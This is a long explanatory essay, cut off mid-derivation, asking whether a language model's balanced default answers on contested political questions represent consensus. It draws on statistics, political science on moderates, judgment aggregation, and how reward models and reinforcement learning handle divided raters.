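# Do a language model's middle-of-the-road answers represent consensus opinion?

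## What a middle answer could stand for

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs trained on very large amounts of text to write new text. When someone asks a chatbot about a disputed political or moral matter without assigning it a viewpoint, the model's default answer is often moderate in tone and gives some room to each of the main positions. Readers can easily take this answer for the consensus, meaning an answer on which a large majority of some named population agrees.

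OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes an example in which a user asks whether taxes on the wealthy should go up. The reply it presents as correct has one paragraph on fairness and funding for public services, another on lost investment and capital flight, and a closing sentence about balancing revenue, economic effects and social values. If a pollster asked a thousand people the same question, many would simply say yes or no, and probably none would answer in that form. It is therefore unclear whose view the reply represents.

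### How a reply comes about

What a middle answer stands for depends partly on how developers train the model. The first stage of training produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. If a certain word follows in 45 percent of similar passages, the model scores best in training by giving that word a probability of 45 percent, and worse by giving it 100 percent. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, so a base model is a probability distribution over all the ways a prompt could continue. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes the base model as an approximation to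 the distribution of its training text.

Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that high probability in such a model means typical, not correct. It also means typical of passages rather than of people. A campaigner who posts about taxes every day counts many times in the training text, while a neighbour with an equally firm opinion who never writes it down does not count at all. Even a flawless base model would therefore hold a distribution of writing about taxes. Only a survey or a vote can supply a population distribution, which is the share of a named group of people that holds each possible answer.

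Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train the model further on example answers and on ratings that mark some answers as better than others. The model still produces a probability distribution over replies, but that distribution no longer simply tracks the original text. Which answers this stage rewards when raters disagree is a large, separate question.

The software produces a reply by picking tokens from the model's probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line divided into one piece per candidate word, with each piece as long as that word's probability. The dart hits the longest piece most often, but many throws land elsewhere. Engineers can instead always take the longest piece, which is called greedy decoding. They can also change the lengths before the throw. A low "temperature" makes long pieces longer and short ones shorter,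 and truncation removes the tiny pieces. The model stays fixed throughout. As *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains, variation between replies to the same prompt comes from the decoding procedure.

One reply is a single draw from the model's distribution of answers, so a reader can learn roughly as much about that distribution from it as a pollster can learn about a country from one respondent.

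### Six readings of the middle

Suppose a survey asks about higher taxes on the wealthy and offers five answers, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly favour), with 3 meaning neither. The shares in this example are invented.

| Answer | Share of people | Equal shares | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 20% | 15 points |
| 2 | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 3 | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 4 | 15% | 20% | 5 points |
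| 5 | 30% | 20% | 10 points |

The mean, or average, is 0.35 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.10 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.30 × 5 = 2.95. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted from 1 to 5. It is 3, because 45 percent of people answered 1 or 2 and the next 10 percent answered 3. The mode, or most common answer, is 1. All three are ordinary ways to summarize a population's answer. A model that answered 3 would match the median and nearly match the mean, but it would probably not match the answer of a person picked at random, because only one person in ten chose 3.

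The scale midpoint is also 3, but only because 3 is the middle of the printed options. If 90 percent of respondents had chosen 5, the midpoint would still be 3, and a model that tends to pick the middle option would still pick it. A single 3 is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks the median opinion, since a model that follows the layout of the form would give the same answer. The midpoint is also not neutral merely because it is in the middle. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, note that a large literature compares models with the zero point of political tests, or with the spread of human answers, and that nobody in it argues that either one is neutral.

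OpenAI's tax reply is a balanced answer, meaning it presents opposing positions without choosing one. It is therefore none of these four things and has no place on the scale. A researcher who records it as a 3 is making a coding decision. The reply also contains no information about what share of people hold each position. It would read the same in a country where 35 percent strongly oppose the tax and 30 percent strongly favour it as in one where 90 percent favour it.

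A sixth possibility is a text that people on both sides approve of. Stray and colleagues, whose 20 issues include taxes on the wealthy, asked people on each side of an issue to rate replies, and they define neutrality by those ratings. They first discard any reply if another pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. From the rest, they choose the reply that the two sides rate most equally. Approval of a reply doesn't imply agreement on the issue, since a supporter and an opponent of the tax can both think the reply is fair and still disagree about the tax.

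A list of both sides often wins broad approval, but not always. One participant who was shown a balanced text on school vouchers objected that the question does not have two sides. Refusing to answer also avoids taking a side, but it may please no one.

The mean, the median and the modal answer summarise opinion, which the scale midpoint does not, but none of them can establish a consensus alone. The population in the table is split nearly down the middle, yet it has the same mean (2.95) and median (3) as a population that agrees, with 95 percent choosing 3 and 5 percent choosing 2.

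All of this assumes that answers are numbers, but chatbots mostly write prose. *Beyond One Output* (2026) reports that people who work with model outputs talked freely about the "distribution" and "diversity" of texts but had no shared way of measuring either. One of them described a batch of stories with many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and asked whether those counted as similar. Similarly, twenty replies on the wealth tax could differ in every sentence and still all avoid taking a side. Whether they count as varied depends on which feature is being measured, and "the average reply" has no meaning until someone chooses one.

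### Two measures of spread

Since the mean and the median can hide a split, researchers also need a measure of how spread out the answers are, usually entropy. If p is the share of people who give an answer, entropy is the sum of −p × log p over all the answers, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. It is zero when everybody gives the same answer and highest when all answers are equally common. For the population in the table, the five terms are 0.53, 0.33, 0.33, 0.41 and 0.52, which add up to about 2.13 bits. The maximum for five answers is 2.32 bits, so this population is at 92 percent of the maximum. The 95-to-5 population has an entropy of 0.29 bits.

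Entropy doesn't depend on which answers are the popular ones. If the same five shares were rearranged as 10, 15, 35, 30 and 10 percent, most people would choose the middle answer or one next to it, but the entropy would still be 2.13 bits. Comparing two sets of shares requires a distance measure. The simplest is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The differences between the table's shares and equal shares add up to 50 percentage points, so the distance is 0.25, meaning a quarter of the people would have to change their answer to make the five shares equal. The distance between the table's population and the rearranged one is 0.45.

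The same arithmetic applies to a model. Suppose a model is asked the survey question a hundred times and answers 3 every time. This is an extreme case of mode collapse, in which a model nearly always gives one answer although many are plausible. The entropy of its answers is zero, and their distance from the population's is 0.90. A model that always answered 1, the position most strongly against the tax, would have a distance of 0.65, so by this measure it would represent these people better than the model that always gives the median.

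### Regression toward the mean

The phrase "regress to the mean", which critics use to complain about language models, has an exact and rather different meaning. In 1886 the English statistician Francis Galton, in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. He multiplied every woman's height by 1.08 to make the sexes comparable, then averaged the two parents' heights to get a "mid-parental" height. The children of unusually tall parents were tall, but less so. On average, children deviated from the general level of 68¼ inches by two-thirds as much as their parents did, so parents three inches above it had children about two inches above it.

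Galton explained this by saying that remote ancestry dilutes what parents pass on, as water dilutes wine. That is probably not the full explanation, because his own table shows the same effect when going from sons back to parents. Men three inches above the general height had parents who were, on average, only one inch above it.

Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, treats regression to the mean as a statistical phenomenon rather than a genetic one, and gives a simulated example. A thousand people have their blood pressure taken twice, with no treatment in between, and 285 exceed the threshold for high pressure the first time. A doctor who calls back only those 285 finds that their average has dropped by more than two points, because some of them had a high first reading partly by chance and usually get a lower one the second time. The thousand as a whole have hardly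 changed, and their readings are as spread out the second time as the first.

Galton's effect thus requires two imperfectly related measurements and a selection of cases that are extreme on one of them. A chatbot's reply about taxes involves neither. The loose claim about models is also that their replies vary less than human opinions do, whereas in Senn's example the spread of the whole group stays the same. The loose claim may still be true, but it needs evidence about models, because it shares only a name with Galton's effect.

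### Lin's objection

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, rejects the claim that a model's middle-of-the-road answers represent consensus opinion, and the slogan that a model is "the average of the internet". Lin argues that training on text teaches a model a whole distribution, including rare patterns, rather than a single average answer. Users see samples from that distribution under particular settings. Bland, consensus-style output is not mathematically inevitable and usually reflects product choices: low temperature or greedy decoding, training that favours generic phrasing, and the same assistant instructions in every conversation. Lin proposes changing the prompts and sampling settings to see whether the blandness goes away.

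The first part of this is right, and it shows that next-token prediction need not produce averages. Lin's evidence for it is less relevant. It includes a gain of 32.6 to 49.0 percent in GPT-4's factual accuracy when the model could use retrieved documents, and a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no professional was expected to play. These cases show that systems built around a model can improve on or depart from what is typical, but they don't show what a default answer to a contested question represents.

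Decoding also explains less than Lin's list suggests, at least for answers on a scale. A model that has learned the shares in the table exactly and answers with a single digit will answer 1 every time under greedy decoding. A temperature of one half squares each share and rescales the results to total 100 percent, which gives 48, 4, 4, 9 and 35 percent. Lowering the temperature therefore makes middle answers rarer here. Decoding can account for a middle answer only where middling text was already the most probable kind.

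Lin has a better case for longer texts, since Aboulalaâ also reports that greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word, produces flat and repetitive prose. But Aboulalaâ says the systems deployed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pick at random from the more likely words by default, so greedy decoding cannot be the main source of their tone.

That leaves the assistant instructions and post-training. Lin concedes that training pressures matter, and also insists that post-training rewrites the weights that hold a model's knowledge rather than adding a detachable filter. If so, Lin's distinction between the distribution and the sample is a weaker defense than it seems. Once post-training has moved most of the probability onto balanced replies, the distribution itself is bland, and a higher temperature will mostly add noise. *The Randomness Floor* (2026) also supports this, finding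 that a model's probabilities are already far from uniform before it has any context, which limits the variety that any sampling method can produce. But this is weak evidence about opinions, because any model that has learned a language must prefer some words to others.

Lin's argument also leaves open how faithfully a model learns a distribution. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) argues that the more widely the possible next words are spread, the harder they are to learn. In their theory, a context with ten equally likely next words takes up about ten times the capacity of a context with only one. They then trained a small model on text whose true probabilities they knew, and measured the spread by an effective number of options, which is the exponential of the entropy (about 4.4 for the five answers in the table). Among contexts that came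 up equally often, the model's error grew with that number. They found the same pattern in two versions of the base model OLMo-2, using the larger model's probabilities in place of the true ones to measure the smaller model's error.

The small model gave some probability to words that never come next, so its output was more varied than the true distribution. This error is a reason to doubt that a model represents a divided public's opinions exactly, but it hardly explains why the model's answers are moderate. The effect should also be small for a question with five answers, and Zucchet and colleagues find that it shrinks as models grow.

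## What averaging does to a divided population

If a model learned a population's opinions without error and reported their average, that average might or might not describe anyone, depending on the population. Statisticians and political theorists were working on this problem long before language models existed.

If 60 percent of a country's people want a 10 percent tax on large fortunes and 40 percent want a 40 percent tax, the mean is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 22 percent, a rate that nobody wants. In a straight vote, 10 percent would beat 22 percent by 60 to 40. The mean has some merit as a compromise, because it is 12 points from what the majority wants and 18 from what the minority wants, whereas a 10 percent rate is 30 points from what the minority wants. Someone who thinks large disappointments matter much more than small ones might well choose 22 percent. But that argument is about which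 policy to adopt, and it doesn't justify reporting 22 percent as what people think.

The more questions there are, the fewer people hold the middle view on all of them. Suppose that 30 percent of people hold the middle view on each of ten issues, and that knowing someone's view on one issue doesn't help predict their view on another. The share who hold the middle view on all ten is then 0.3 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 6 in a million. A country of 50 million adults would have about 300 such people, even if the middle view were the most common one on every issue.

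Real opinions are correlated, which raises the share of people who hold all ten middle views. If the same 30 percent of people were in the middle on every issue, that share would be 30 percent. But the correlation has to be very strong for the share to be large. Suppose someone with the middle view on one issue has a 50 percent chance, instead of 30, of holding it on the next. The share with all ten is then 0.3 × 0.5⁹, or about 590 in a million, which is about a hundred times the share without correlation but still less than one in a thousand. Even a 90 percent chance at each step raises it only to about 12 percent.

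### The average man

In 1835 the Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet made the average person a subject of scientific study. Astronomers averaged repeated measurements of a star's position to cancel the errors, and Quetelet applied the same reasoning to people. The chest measurements of more than 5,000 Scottish soldiers followed the same bell-shaped curve as astronomers' errors, and he argued that they looked like thousands of clumsy measurements of a single chest. He went on to treat the "average man", who had the average amount of every physical and moral quality, as a standard of beauty and goodness.

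The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot objected in 1843 that the average man might be impossible. He pointed out that averaging the sides of many right-angled triangles generally doesn't produce a right-angled triangle. For example, triangles with sides of 3, 4, 5 and 12, 5, 13 have average sides of 7.5, 4.5 and 9. The squares of the two shorter sides add up to 76.5, but in a right-angled triangle they would add up to 81, the square of the longest side. Averaging each side separately doesn't preserve the relationship between the sides that makes a triangle right-angled.

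A century later, Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, used the records of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel to count how many were average. He chose ten measurements useful for designing clothes, and counted a man as approximately average on one of them if he was within about three-tenths of a standard deviation of the mean. On most measurements, between a quarter and a third of the men met this standard. Daniels then applied the ten tests one after another. The last column below shows how many men would have remained if the measurements were unrelated, calculated by multiplying the shares who passed each test separately.

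| Measurement added | Men remaining | If unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Stature | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

Body measurements are correlated, since tall men tend to have long arms and legs. This is why 28 men passed the first five tests when chance alone would have left 6, but the correlation only delayed the point at which no men were left. Daniels also looked at 100 further measurements of one of the two men who had passed nine tests, and only 62 of them fell within the middle 40 percent of the population.

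The finding that no man passed all ten tests depends on Daniels's cutoff for "average", which he admits was arbitrary. If "average" had meant the middle half of the men on each measurement, about 4 of the 4,063 would have passed all ten if the measurements were independent. Because the measurements are correlated, more would have passed, but probably still only a small minority.

### Do political moderates hold moderate views?

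Political scientists have the same difficulty when they place people on a scale from liberal to conservative. They usually ask many yes-or-no questions and combine the answers into one score, and most people score near the centre. A score near the centre can come from mild views on everything or from strong views that cancel out. Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, gives the example of a voter who would bar gay people from teaching in public schools and would also open the borders to unlimited immigration. She gives a conservative answer to a question about gay marriage and a liberal answer to one about immigration, so she counts as a moderate.

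To find out how common this is, Broockman ran national surveys on twelve issues and described seven concrete policies for each, numbered from liberal to conservative. Option 3 was the usual Democratic position, option 5 the usual Republican one, and option 4 a moderate policy between them. Options 1 and 2 were too liberal for most Democratic politicians to support, and options 6 and 7 were too conservative for most Republican politicians.

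| Option | Taxes | Immigration | Average of 12 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most liberal) | 13% | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 17% | 17% |
| 3 (Democratic) | 28% | 13% | 19% |
| 4 (moderate) | 5% | 9% | 18% |
| 5 (Republican) | 3% | 15% | 19% |
| 6 | 16% | 13% | 9% |
| 7 (most conservative) | 4% | 29% | 9% |

When Broockman averaged each person's twelve answers, most of the averages were near 4. But on a typical issue, only 18 percent of people chose option 4, while about 45 percent chose one of the four outer options. On immigration, the most common answer was the most conservative policy available. People with centrist scores were no more likely to support moderate policies than people with extreme scores.

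Broockman asked 515 people the same questions a second time. Answers to the same question in the two rounds had a correlation of 0.56, but answers to different questions had a correlation of only 0.13. Careless answering lowers both numbers, and the standard correction for it, here dividing 0.13 by 0.56, raises the correlation between issues to about 0.23. That is still much closer to what we would expect if the issues were unrelated than if the same people were in the middle every time.

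In *Moderates*, Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) come to a different conclusion. A genuine moderate will also give a mix of liberal and conservative answers, but in a predictable pattern. Someone with a moderate view of the minimum wage will oppose abolishing it, which is the liberal answer, and oppose raising it to 15 dollars an hour, which is the conservative one. Fowler, Hill and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the answers of 285,485 survey respondents. They estimate that 72.8 percent answer from a position on a single left-right line, 20.7 percent have real views that don't fit the line, and 6.5 percent answer at random.

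Chris Tausanovitch and his colleagues define moderates as the middle third of people on the line from liberal to conservative. On questions left out of their statistical model, these moderates took unpopular positions (those shared by fewer than 35 percent of respondents) less often than liberals and conservatives did. Tausanovitch said in the Los Angeles Times' *Political moderates are having their moment* (2022) that the middle is the most common place for the public to be.

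In a reply also titled *Moderates*, Broockman and Lauderdale (2025) object to how the model sorts people. People whose views fit the left-right line can be anywhere along it, but those whose views don't fit must all share a single profile of answers. If that profile is libertarian, meaning conservative on economics and liberal on social questions, people with the reverse combination don't match it, so the model tends to put them on the line, often near its centre. To measure the error, Broockman and Lauderdale simulated 5,000 people whose views in 15 areas were unrelated, and mixed them with 10,000 simulated people whose views followed the line partly or wholly. The model put three quarters of the 5,000 on the line.

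This objection makes the 72.8 percent figure hard to rely on, but it does not show that genuine moderates are rare, and the minimum-wage pattern is good evidence that some exist. Broockman's 18 percent is also less stark than it looks, because it depends on where he and his assistants placed the options. More than half of the answers on a typical issue were 3, 4 or 5, the range between the two parties' usual positions. So some people with centrist scores hold moderate views and many others hold a mix of strong ones, but nobody yet has a good estimate of how many there are of each. Broockman and Lauderdale recommend asking the same people graded questions on each issue several times, since a yes-or-no answer alone cannot show that a view is moderate.

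The moderates that Fowler and colleagues identify are close together on a general scale, but they split almost evenly on some policies. Forty-eight percent of them wanted to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, and 49 percent wanted to eliminate the income tax.

*Only 8% of "moderates" actually want moderation* (Morris, 2026) describes a Blue Rose Research survey that asked thousands of Americans what their ideal party would stand for. A language model sorted their descriptions into five groups, and only 8 percent of self-described moderates fell into the group that wanted a moderate party. Morris, who has long argued against centrism as an electoral strategy, thinks many people use "moderate" to mean that they are not extremists. *Should Moving to the Middle Win Candidates Votes?* (Broockman and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 6,000 participants that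 fits the idea of a divided middle. Candidates who moved toward the other party's positions won some voters and lost others who had preferred the original position.

### When majorities contradict one another

Using the majority position on each issue instead of the mean has the same problem. Broockman imagines five voters and five issues. Each voter takes the liberal side on three of the issues, and each issue has a liberal majority of three to two. A politician who follows the majority on each issue will take the liberal side on all five, although none of the voters does.

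When the questions are logically connected, the majority's answers can even contradict one another. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit study this problem, called the "discursive dilemma", in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2001). Suppose three people vote on two statements about the tax and on whether both are true. If one person accepts both statements, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second, then each statement wins two to one, but a majority also denies that both are true.

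| | p: it would raise a lot of money | q: the state would spend the money well | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three people is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q, and rejects "p and q". A text that stated the majority view on each sentence would therefore contradict itself.

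List and Pettit prove that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. They consider procedures that accept any consistent set of judgments from each person, count everyone equally, and settle every statement by the same rule, based only on people's judgments on that statement. No such procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of collective judgments.

The three people collectively accept "p and q" if they vote on p and q separately and combine the results, but reject it if they vote only on "p and q". Both procedures are reasonable, so there may be no fact about what the three think collectively until someone chooses a procedure.

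List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, shows that the contradiction cannot arise if people can be placed in a single left-to-right order where, for every statement, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. If the number of people is odd, the majority then agrees with the middle person on every statement, and the middle person is consistent. Ann, Ben and Carla can't be ordered this way. Carla must be at one end because only she rejects p, and Ben must be at the other because only he rejects q. That leaves Ann, the only one who accepts "p and q", in the middle, with people who reject it on both sides of her.

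If Fowler and colleagues are right in the dispute over moderates, and a single left-right line explains most people's opinions, then the majority positions on many issues, taken together, should be close to the views of some real person in the middle. If Broockman is right, it is possible that nobody holds that combination of views.

### Simpson's paradox

An average over a mixed population can also misrepresent how its groups differ. Suppose ten graduates and ten non-graduates say whether they favour the tax.

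| | Graduates in favour | Non-graduates in favour |
|---|---|---|
| City | 2 of 2 (100%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Countryside | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| Together | 4 of 10 (40%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

Graduates favour the tax more than non-graduates do in both the city and the countryside, but less overall, because most non-graduates live in the city, where the tax is popular. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. In a well-known real case, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 percent of the men and 35 percent of the women who applied for graduate study in 1973. Within departments the gap mostly disappeared or reversed, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

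Each way of counting suits a different question. Someone who knows only that a person is a graduate should guess a 40 percent chance of support, while someone who wants to know whether education is linked to support among neighbours should look at the city and the countryside separately. But the combined figure depends on the mix of urban and rural graduates in the sample as well as on their opinions. It would rise if six of the eight rural graduates moved to the city and adopted its views, but it would also rise if six rural graduates were missing from the sample and nobody had changed their mind.

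### When averaging works

The most famous success of averaging comes from a livestock show where visitors guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Galton (1907) collected 787 of the guesses for *Vox Populi*. The median was 1,207 pounds, 0.8 percent above the actual weight of 1,198. Galton chose the median on the democratic ground that a majority of the guessers would consider any other figure too high or too low. Later writers usually praise the mean, which was 1,197 pounds, but Galton gave it only in answer to a question and never argued for it, as Overcoming Bias' *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?* points out.

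Averaging worked here because all the guesses were about one quantity with one true value, and because the errors largely cancelled. Errors cancel this way only when people err on both sides of the truth and do so independently. If a single guess is typically 80 pounds off, the mean of 787 independent guesses is typically off by 80 divided by the square root of 787, or about 3 pounds. If the guessers influence each other, or all make the same mistake, averaging helps much less. With a correlation of just 0.1 between any two people's errors, the mean is typically off by about 25 pounds, and adding more people hardly reduces that.

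Doubts about whether Galton's crowd was typical arose from the start. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, argued that the competitors were experts. Galton replied that this was unlikely because there were too many competitors and too many wild guesses, but he conceded that he had no facts to test the claim.

Galton also wrote, in a passage quoted in the blog post *vox populi* (2011), that the average competitor was probably about as well equipped to judge the ox as the average voter is to judge most political issues. The comparison is fair for some political questions, such as how much money a 40 percent tax would raise. That question has one true answer, and an average of many estimates may come close to it, although supporters of the same party probably tend to err in the same direction.

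People who want the rich to pay 10 percent in tax and people who want them to pay 40 percent disagree because they weigh fairness, freedom and economic growth differently, not because some of them have misjudged a single true number. Averaging their answers removes that disagreement as if it were error. Broockman's repeated survey supports this reading, because people's answers on the same issue were fairly stable from one round to the next. If the answers were only random errors around a shared value, a person far to the left of the average in one round would be no more likely than anyone else to be there in the next.

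Even if moral questions have true answers and lasting disagreement about them is just error, averaging people's answers would be a poor way to correct it. People take many of their values from their families, religions and parties, and errors with a common source don't cancel. Asking a million people about the tax instead of a thousand would give a more precise estimate of the mean, 22 percent, but no more reason to think that 22 percent is right.

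## What training rewards when people disagree

Developers train a language model in stages, none of which averages people's opinions. Each stage has its own measure of success, and each measure favours a different summary of a divided population. The most common view scores well on some measures, while on others a balanced reply can score highest even if it is few people's first choice.

### Text prediction and decoding

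Pretraining, the stage that produces the base model, can at best teach the model how common each view is in its training text, where people who write more count for more. Suppose 40 percent of people favour a wealth tax and 60 percent oppose it, but each supporter writes three pages about it and each opponent writes one. Supporters then write 120 of every 180 pages, or 67 percent. If the developer filters out half of the opponents' pages, perhaps because many come from comment sections full of insults, the supporters' share rises to 80 percent.

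These numbers are invented, but *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) describes the same kind of skew. Some people have fewer chances to publish their opinions where training text is collected, and some opinions spread more easily than others.

At a low temperature, the model mostly produces the most probable continuation. For a one-word answer, that is the most common view in the training text. For a longer answer it may not be, because the model assigns probabilities to wordings rather than views. A bland answer can be the most probable simply because there are fewer ways to word it. Suppose 60 percent of texts on the tax support it, in twenty different wordings of 3 percent each, and the other 40 percent all use the same stock sentence, saying that the issue is complex and has arguments on both sides. The stock sentence is the most probable text, although most writers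 took a side. If each wording were a single token, a temperature of one half would raise the stock sentence's share from 40 to about 90 percent.

### Matching an unknown user

Li and colleagues also give a short proof that a model rewarded for agreeing with its user earns the most reward by always stating the most common view. They suggest this is why GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 gave less varied answers than Americans did to two survey questions.

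Suppose a share p of people holds one view and everyone else holds the other. The model doesn't know which kind of user it has, and it states the first view with probability q. Its chance of matching the user is

q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p).

This chance changes by 2p − 1 for each unit of increase in q. That is positive whenever p is more than half, so the model should then raise q to 1. With more than two views, the chance of a match is the sum of p × q over all of them. This sum is a weighted average of the shares p, so it can't be larger than the largest share, and it reaches that share if the model always states the most common view.

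In the invented survey on taxing the wealthy, 35, 10, 10, 15 and 30 percent of people chose answers 1 to 5, respectively. A model that always answers 1 matches its user 35 percent of the time. A model that gives each answer as often as people do matches 25.5 percent of the time, and one that always gives the middle answer, 3, matches 10 percent.

The result changes if near misses earn partial credit. If users mark an answer down by its distance from their own, the best single answer to give everyone is the median. Here the median is 3, which is 1.55 steps from a user's view on average, compared with 1.95 for answer 1. If users mark it down by the square of the distance, the best answer is the one closest to the mean, which is also 3. Training therefore pushes a model toward the most common answer if users accept only their own view, but toward the centre if they prefer closer answers.

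Li and colleagues apply their proof to language models because, they argue, training maximises the accuracy or the likelihood of outputs. But these two goals have different solutions. Maximising accuracy means always giving answer 1, whereas maximising likelihood means giving it a probability of 35 percent. Pretraining maximises likelihood, so the proof doesn't apply to it. The proof applies to later training to the extent that this rewards agreement with the user, and there it predicts a middle answer only where the middle is already the most common view.

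### Example answers

The first step of post-training is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example answers. The training objective is the same as in pretraining, so the model again learns how common each view is in its text, but the text is now a much smaller set that the developer has chosen. If the people who write the examples are told to present both sides, the model will learn to do that, whatever their own opinions are.

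This step does not inherently make answers more uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model's output can be more or less varied than its target, depending on the model and the dataset. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the same training methods led to different amounts of variety on different data.

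### Reward models and the Borda count

Developers then usually collect comparisons. A rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices, developers train a reward model, which is a second network that gives each reply a score. The standard way to connect scores with choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If replies a and b have scores u(a) and u(b), then

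probability that a rater prefers a to b = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

Equal scores give each answer a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a lead of 0.85 gives the higher-scoring answer a 70 percent chance. The formula describes a single person with fixed tastes who sometimes wavers, so it can't represent two groups who steadily disagree. If 70 percent of raters always prefer answer a and 30 percent always prefer answer b, the reward model learns the same scores as it would from one rater who prefers a seven times out of ten.

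In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's politics. They prove that a reward model trained on these choices ranks replies by their Borda count. This is the share of raters who prefer a given reply to another, averaged over the other replies.

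This happens because training adjusts the scores until each reply's predicted wins equal its wins in the data. A higher score means more predicted wins, so replies that won more often end up with higher scores. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of replies is equally likely to come up.

Suppose raters compare three replies about the wealth tax. A argues for it, B argues against it, and C is balanced. Forty-five percent of the raters rank them A, C, B, 35 percent rank them B, C, A, and 20 percent rank them C, A, B.

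| Reply | Put it first | Prefer it to A | Prefer it to B | Prefer it to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (for the tax) | 45% | – | 65% | 45% | 0.55 |
| B (against the tax) | 35% | 35% | – | 35% | 0.35 |
| C (balanced) | 20% | 55% | 65% | – | 0.60 |

C wins with 0.60, although only one rater in five puts it first. It wins because nearly all the others put it second, and a comparison between two replies can't show that a rater would have preferred a third. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also count each reply as a tie with itself, which changes the numbers but not the order.)

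Reward models don't always favour the balanced reply, C. Without the third group, if 60 percent of raters rank the replies A, C, B and 40 percent rank them B, C, A, then A beats both other replies by 60 to 40 and scores 0.60. C loses to A by 40 to 60 and beats B by 60 to 40, so it scores 0.50, and B scores 0.40. Whenever two opposed groups both put C second, C scores exactly 0.50 and the majority's reply scores the majority's share of raters. If some raters put C first, C wins as long as each side makes up less than half of the raters. A reward model that prefers the balanced reply may therefore have learned from raters who were far from consensus, with no side in the majority.

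The winner also depends on which replies are compared. In the 60/40 population, suppose there are also two clumsier versions of B, which all raters rank just below B. B beats both every time, so its score rises from 0.40 to 0.70, while A's stays at 0.60. The minority's reply now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about the tax. In practice, the replies usually come from the model after supervised fine-tuning, so the habits it learned from its example answers affect which replies the raters can choose between.

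Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80 percent and lose one point each from reading about the grant, while the other 20 percent gain twenty points each. Mentioning the grant benefits users by 3.2 points on average, but it loses the comparison by 80 to 20, so the reward model learns to favor answers that omit it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. In their simulation, a hidden coin flip decided how much raters liked some of the options, and the learned scores followed the Borda count, not the average. They also warn that giving weight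 to intense preferences would give the most influence to the people with the most extreme ones.

Under a Borda count, raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the three-group example, suppose that 20 of the 45 percent who favour A falsely rank C, the balanced reply, last. C falls to 0.50, and A wins with 0.55. But if all 45 percent do this, B, their real last choice, wins with 0.575.

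### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Without other constraints, the model ends up with a single reply. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that this happens even if the scores capture human preferences perfectly. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give an example in which 51 percent of raters prefer one reply and 49 percent prefer another. The first reply scores slightly higher, so a model that only maximises its score will give it every time.

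Developers therefore subtract a penalty when the model moves away from a reference model, which is normally the model as it was before this step. The penalty is a weight, β, multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure that is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as they move apart. For two replies, the best trade-off is easy to derive. Let s be the probability that the reference model gives to the first reply, q the probability that the trained model gives to it, and d its lead in score. Training then maximises

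q × d − β × [q × log(q/s) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − s))].

At the maximum, a small change in q makes no difference, which gives

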